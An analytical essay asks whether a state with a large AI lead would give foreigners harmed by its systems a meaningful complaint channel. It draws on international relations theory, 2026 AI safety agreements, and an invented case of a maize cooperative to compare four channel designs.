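The United States gave Europeans a surveillance court because its companies needed European data. A country with a long lead in artificial intelligence might need much less from foreigners while having far more power over their lives. An AI hegemon is a state, or a state together with its companies, whose lead in AI lets it set terms for people abroad who can't vote there. It might decide which countries can buy the best AI systems, or run the software that foreign banks use to choose borrowers.

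Nobody has yet built a complaint channel for such a power, so much of the argument about one is inference from weaker institutions.

### Who wants such a lead, and who fears it

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for a lead of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its opponents would do better to accept its terms than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also used the name "entente", and that the idea was gaining ground among national security and technology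 experts in the United States and allied countries.

Amodei sounded more worried in a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on in January. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that he was unsure whether its political systems were mature enough to handle it.

The American government wants to lead in AI. In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Michael Kratsios, now his science adviser, told Congress that American AI should become "a default AI of the world", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The government is also working more closely with American AI companies. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to use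 the systems of eight leading AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A foreigner harmed by such a system may find it hard to tell whether a company or a government made the decision.

Other writers are mainly concerned that AI could reduce people's influence over their own societies. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people seizing power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues from the same year, describes a danger that requires no plot. Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent, and they may serve people less well as AI takes over the work. Foreigners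 would start with even less influence over a country that leads in AI, because they can't vote there.

### What the 2026 agreements offer people abroad

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have a board committee oversee everyone else. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

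None of these four layers gives people a way to complain. An auditor might discover a fault that harms foreigners, but a farmer in Zambia has no right to ask the auditor to look for one. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

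The Paris Call of 9 November comes a little closer. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but not the United States or China. The policy makers who signed it recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". They set up no procedure for people who are harmed, and one of their stated aims is to give AI companies legal certainty.

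They also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders". A generous government might let a foreign farmers' group use such a channel. But the channels are for warnings about systemic risks, and nobody has promised an answer or a remedy. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the whole agreement lacked enforcement power.

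Neither the accord nor the Paris Call gives affected people abroad a way to complain. The Data Protection Review Court and Meta's Oversight Board are closer to a hegemon's complaint channel.

### Why a leading state might bind itself

The political scientist John Ikenberry offers the best-known reason to expect more from a hegemon. In *After Victory* (2000), he asks what a state does with the sudden advantage it gains from winning a major war. It can dominate other states, abandon them, or build institutions that limit its own power as well as theirs.

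Building institutions can benefit both a leading state and weaker ones. The weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or desert them, while the leader wants their cooperation without having to force it each time. So the leader accepts some limits, and the others commit to an order that suits it. After 1945 the United States did this through the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and other bodies. According to Ikenberry, its open political system also reassured its allies by giving them "voice opportunities", or chances to be heard in Washington.

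A complaint channel could be another institution of this kind. But Ikenberry was writing about giving governments a voice, and a government may not want to speak up for a village it dislikes.

Ikenberry also argued that a wider gap in power makes the bargain easier to reach, since the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and the others have more to fear. An AI hegemon's lead could be very wide, which by this argument would make a bargain easier. But the leader gives up those gains partly to secure its position for later, so a leader that expects to stay ahead has less reason to make the bargain.

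Suppose a leading state can gain 10 units a year by dominating others or 7 by binding itself, and its lead ends after ten years. If it dominated the other states, they then shut it out and it gains nothing more, but if it bound itself, the institutions it built still bring it 5 units a year.

| Over thirty years | Lead lasts ten years | Lead lasts thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| It dominates | 100 | 300 |
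| It binds itself | 170 | 210 |

With these figures, the state does better by binding itself only if it thinks it has more than a 56 per cent chance of losing its lead after ten years. A hegemon whose AI was helping to build even better AI might think the chance was much lower. But a state can misjudge how long its lead will last, so a cautious one might bind itself as insurance.

### The realist reply

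Realists, who think that power matters far more than institutions in world politics, reply that a state strong enough to commit itself to limits can also abandon them. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of how victorious states showed restraint but doubted that institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power.

*American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) recounts a disagreement between two other realists about whether a dominant state would face organized opposition. Kenneth Waltz thought that a state without rivals is dangerously unrestrained, and that weaker states would eventually form a coalition against it. William Wohlforth thought the American lead was so great that no such coalition could succeed, and that no major power would risk the "focused enmity" of the United States. Wohlforth's view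 is much worse for complainants, because if Waltz is right, the coalition might one day supply the outside pressure that complaint channels seem to need.

The Iraq War and the first Trump administration gave the realists better evidence. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry reassesses the book's argument in light of both and calls the administration's policy a "radical assault" on the order the United States had built. He has conceded that he initially overstated the case for continuity.

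There is also some doubt about how much the institutions achieved. *Pushing Restraint*, a review in The National Interest, objected that the great postwar settlements owed a lot to circumstances, such as the rapid demobilisation of armies in 1919. Ikenberry acknowledged that the effect of the institutions after 1945 is hard to judge because the Cold War gave the allies a common enemy.

The realists are right that a hegemon can leave its own institutions, but leaving may cause it a lot of trouble. A complaint channel that the hegemon can abolish will still restrain it when getting its way matters less to it than avoiding the trouble of abolishing the channel.

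### The laundering argument

Critics of grievance mechanisms could argue that an AI hegemon would have no need to withdraw from its complaint channel, because the channel would make its authority look legitimate without restraining it.

1. A complaint restrains officials when somebody above them hears it and cares. Nobody is above an AI hegemon.
2. Institutions also give way to people whose work, cooperation or belief they need. An AI hegemon needs less of these from foreigners.
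3. Institutions satisfy some complainants so that others will keep bringing them information. AI can collect the information without those concessions.
4. People whose complaints fail may find each other and protest. AI can give each of them a persuasive answer in private.

Therefore the channel makes the hegemon look answerable and leaves it free to do as it likes.

### Whether anyone would hear the alarm

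Complaints often work like fire alarms, alerting a superior to what a subordinate has done. An AI hegemon would have many subordinates, including companies, regulators and foreign contractors. If its leaders disliked what one of these had done to foreigners, a complaint could bring quick results. Good evidence for this comes from China, where public complaints about polluting factories greatly reduced violations of the state's own limits. So the claim that nobody would hear the alarm applies only to complaints about the leaders' own policy.

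Even then, a democratic hegemon's leaders have voters, courts and political rivals to worry about. Foreigners have sometimes gained from this, as when American opposition to a loan for moving farmers into Qinghai helped Tibetan campaigners at the World Bank. But American politicians already cared about Tibet. Voters are less likely to punish their government for refusing fertiliser loans in a country they seldom hear about, especially if the refusals bring them cheaper goods.

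If the hegemon's leaders had used AI to escape accountability to their own voters, a risk the Forethought report describes, this objection would fail altogether. Nobody at home could force them to listen to a foreigner's complaint.

### What a hegemon would still need from foreigners

Fairly good evidence supports the claim that hegemons yield only to people they need. The Security Council and the United States both changed their procedures after European courts threatened something they needed, and the model of concessions leads to the same conclusion.

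It is much less certain that an AI hegemon would need little from others. AI depends on very long supply chains. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. A country that wants its AI to become the world's default also needs foreigners to choose it. Basu reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, made the commercial argument at the signing of the White House accord that "safety is how trust is earned".

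Foreign customers can bargain only while they have an alternative. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes proposed one in November 2025, in which states would pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, partly to protect their sovereignty as AI becomes concentrated in a few hands. Without such an alternative, a bank that has rebuilt its lending around the hegemon's software may depend on the hegemon far more than the reverse.

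The suppliers and large customers with the bargaining power to make demands on a hegemon, such as ASML, are also seldom the people who get hurt. A maize farmer who is harmed has no such power.

A hegemon that no longer needed anyone to believe in it would have no reason to launder its authority and might not bother with a complaint channel at all. The laundering argument therefore works best for a hegemon that can ignore the foreigners it harms but still needs the good opinion of some other audience, such as its own voters, allied governments or the engineers who build its systems. That audience must also not look very closely at the results. Such audiences exist, as American judges showed when they trusted employers' grievance procedures without examining them. But campaigners can inform an audience, so laundering is less secure than the argument implies.

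### Getting the information without the concessions

Institutions learn a great deal from complaints, but people complain only if they think it might help. A family that must spend $50 to seek $1,000 will do so only if its chance of success is at least one in twenty. An institution that wants to keep hearing from such families therefore has to satisfy about one in twenty of them. If an AI assistant cuts the cost of complaining to 50 cents, the institution has to satisfy only about one in 2,000.

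A hegemon might not have to wait for complaints, because its AI could look for signs of trouble in loan repayments, satellite images or public messages.

AI could also help the hegemon decide whom to satisfy, by predicting which complaints other people might join. Suppose a policy harms 100 villages, of which only five could organise a damaging boycott. Officials who can't tell which five might compensate 40 villages to be safe. If an AI could identify the five, officials could compensate only those, and the other 35 would lose their compensation. Nobody has tested such a system on complaints, so this is an inference, but the AI would only need to be good at prediction.

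More information could also help the people who complain. Many harms are mistakes that the hegemon would be willing to correct, and an AI that reads every complaint could find a fault affecting thousands of people much sooner than human investigators could. Records of those complaints would also make it harder for the hegemon to claim ignorance. If a company's own system has sorted 40,000 complaints under the same fault, a court or auditor that obtains the records will have evidence that the company knew about it.

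The information the hegemon gets from complaints may also get worse. People will stop complaining if they suspect that the hegemon uses complaints to identify troublemakers. If complaints are easy to file, rivals and swindlers can also send in thousands of false ones, and the hegemon would then need some way to check which complainants were real.

### A private answer for everyone

Goffman's consolers in restaurants and department stores could deal with only one angry customer at a time. An AI could listen to a million people at once, in their own languages, without getting tired or irritable.

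There is some evidence that it could change their minds. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. AI has improved a lot since then. But those theories were mostly false, so the chatbot had the facts on its side. An AI would not have that advantage with farmers who really have lost their loans and can see that they have no seed.

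Giving people a voice can also backfire if they think the listener is only pretending to consider their views. They might soon suspect this of an AI that is always polite but never changes a decision.

Complainants, too, can use AI to draft and translate complaints, find the rule that the institution broke and search for other people with the same problem. This could help at the development banks, where complaint offices are far more likely to accept complaints that an NGO supports. If only a quarter of that gap comes from help that AI could also give, AI could raise the acceptance rate for unsupported complaints from 26 per cent to between 36 and 39 per cent.

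Who runs the complainants' AI matters, because a hegemon could withdraw its own assistant or make it unhelpful to people who want to complain about the hegemon. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is much harder to take away. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories of the Paris Call want to preserve the benefits of such models for research, innovation and safety, but also worry about people removing the models' safeguards.

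Whether AI isolates complainants or brings them together may depend on the channel's secrecy rules. If the channel publishes complaints with the names removed, a village can use AI to find fifty others with the same grievance in an afternoon, but if every complaint is confidential, only the hegemon can see the pattern.

### A farmers' cooperative and four designs

To compare possible channels, imagine a cooperative of 400 maize farmers that borrows $200,000 every spring for seed and fertiliser and repays it after the harvest. Every bank in the region uses an AI credit system run by a company in the hegemon state. This year the system refuses the loan, and the farmers must plant within six weeks.

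The system may have cut the farmers off because it mistook resting fields for a failed crop in satellite images, or because the hegemon's government told the company to cut off districts that sell grain to a rival. The farmers get the same message either way. Suppose the system has cut off 1,000 cooperatives, 920 of them by mistake and 80 because of the government's policy.

The hegemon loses nothing by correcting a mistake. The policy is worth 8 units to it, or 0.1 units for each of the 80 cooperatives. If it cares only about its own gain, it will obey a complaint channel until it loses more from the exemptions than it would from ignoring or abolishing the channel.

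| Design | Cost of ignoring or abolishing it | Cooperatives it can protect from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An inbox answered by the hegemon's AI | 0 | 0 |
| An advisory board | 1 | Up to 10 |
| A binding tribunal that the hegemon can abolish | 3 | Up to 30 |
| A binding tribunal backed by states that supply the hegemon | 3, plus 10 if they stop supplying it | Between 30 and all 80 |

All the figures are invented. The order of the designs matters more than the sizes of the gaps between them.

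With the inbox, the cooperative writes in its own language and gets an answer within a minute. If its case was a mistake, the AI rechecks the images and restores the loan in time for planting. An inbox that corrected nine mistakes in ten would help 828 cooperatives, more than any slower procedure could in six weeks, and the company could truthfully announce that it had resolved 83 per cent of complaints. The 80 cooperatives cut off by the policy would each get a courteous letter about risk in their district, without learning about the other 79.

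The evidence supports expecting leaders to correct mistakes they never wanted, as the Chinese government did with its polluters. It is an inference that an AI would correct them this quickly and reliably, and that the courteous letters would keep the 80 cooperatives quiet.

The advisory board hears a few dozen cases a year and takes months over each, so the cooperative misses its planting season. But if board members can see the government's instructions to the company, they can reveal publicly that the refusal was deliberate. The other cooperatives would then know they shared a grievance. The hegemon might exempt the few that the board named and keep the policy for everyone else.

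The audit of IFC's palm oil investments is evidence that such a body can uncover what outsiders could not, since it revealed that IFC's investment department had overruled its environmental staff. Meta's unfinished work on its Oversight Board's policy recommendations suggests that advice seldom gets a company to change its rules quickly. A hegemon might not show such a board its instructions at all, because it would be strongly tempted to call them secret. The board might then mistake a policy for a software fault.

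**A tribunal the hegemon can abolish.** The cooperative asks the judges to restore its credit until they have heard the case. If the judges can order this and do so quickly, the farmers can plant. The hegemon obeys because it loses only 0.1 units by exempting one cooperative. Other cooperatives then bring the same case. After the thirtieth, the hegemon would be better off abolishing the tribunal than continuing to obey it. It could also remove credit decisions from the tribunal's jurisdiction, which would attract less attention. Judges who foresee this may decide each case on narrow grounds and avoid ruling on the policy.

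IFC's directors did something similar when they ordered the CAO to suspend its other microfinance cases after its finding on Cambodia. The judges' caution is an inference, and it would be hard to prove even if it were real, because a narrow ruling may just be good law. The tribunal still does more against the policy than the inbox or the advisory board does. If the cooperatives are all the same size, 30 of them represent 12,000 farmers.

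**The tribunal backed by suppliers.** Now several states that make essential parts for the hegemon's chips announce that they will stop supplying it if it defies the tribunal. If the hegemon thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they will carry out the threat, it expects to lose 3 + 0.6 × 10, or 9 units, by defying the tribunal, which is more than the policy is worth. It gives up the policy, and all 80 cooperatives get their loans. If it thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, it expects to lose 7 units, and the tribunal can protect no more than 70 cooperatives.

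The best evidence for this design is what European courts achieved against the Security Council and American intelligence agencies. But in both cases Europe was enforcing its own law, and it did not have to give up valuable exports for the sake of farmers on another continent. The most doubtful inference in the thought experiment is that the suppliers would make that sacrifice. The hegemon could threaten to cut them off from its AI in return, and Wohlforth's point about states avoiding a superpower's enmity would apply to them too.

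The threat would be more credible if the tribunal also heard complaints from the suppliers' own citizens, because the suppliers would then be defending a tribunal they needed themselves. But they might prefer to reserve it for their own citizens, just as the Data Protection Review Court is open only to people from countries that have something to bargain with. A poor country that sells the hegemon nothing important would have to persuade the suppliers to let its farmers bring complaints.

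The suppliers' power may not last either. A hegemon with excellent AI would try to design replacements for their parts or learn to make them itself. If doing without the suppliers' parts eventually meant a loss of only 4 units, its total loss from defiance would be just 7 even if retaliation were certain, and it could again keep the policy for some of the cooperatives. States that want such a tribunal would therefore do best to negotiate it early, while the hegemon still needs their parts and is unsure how long its lead will last.
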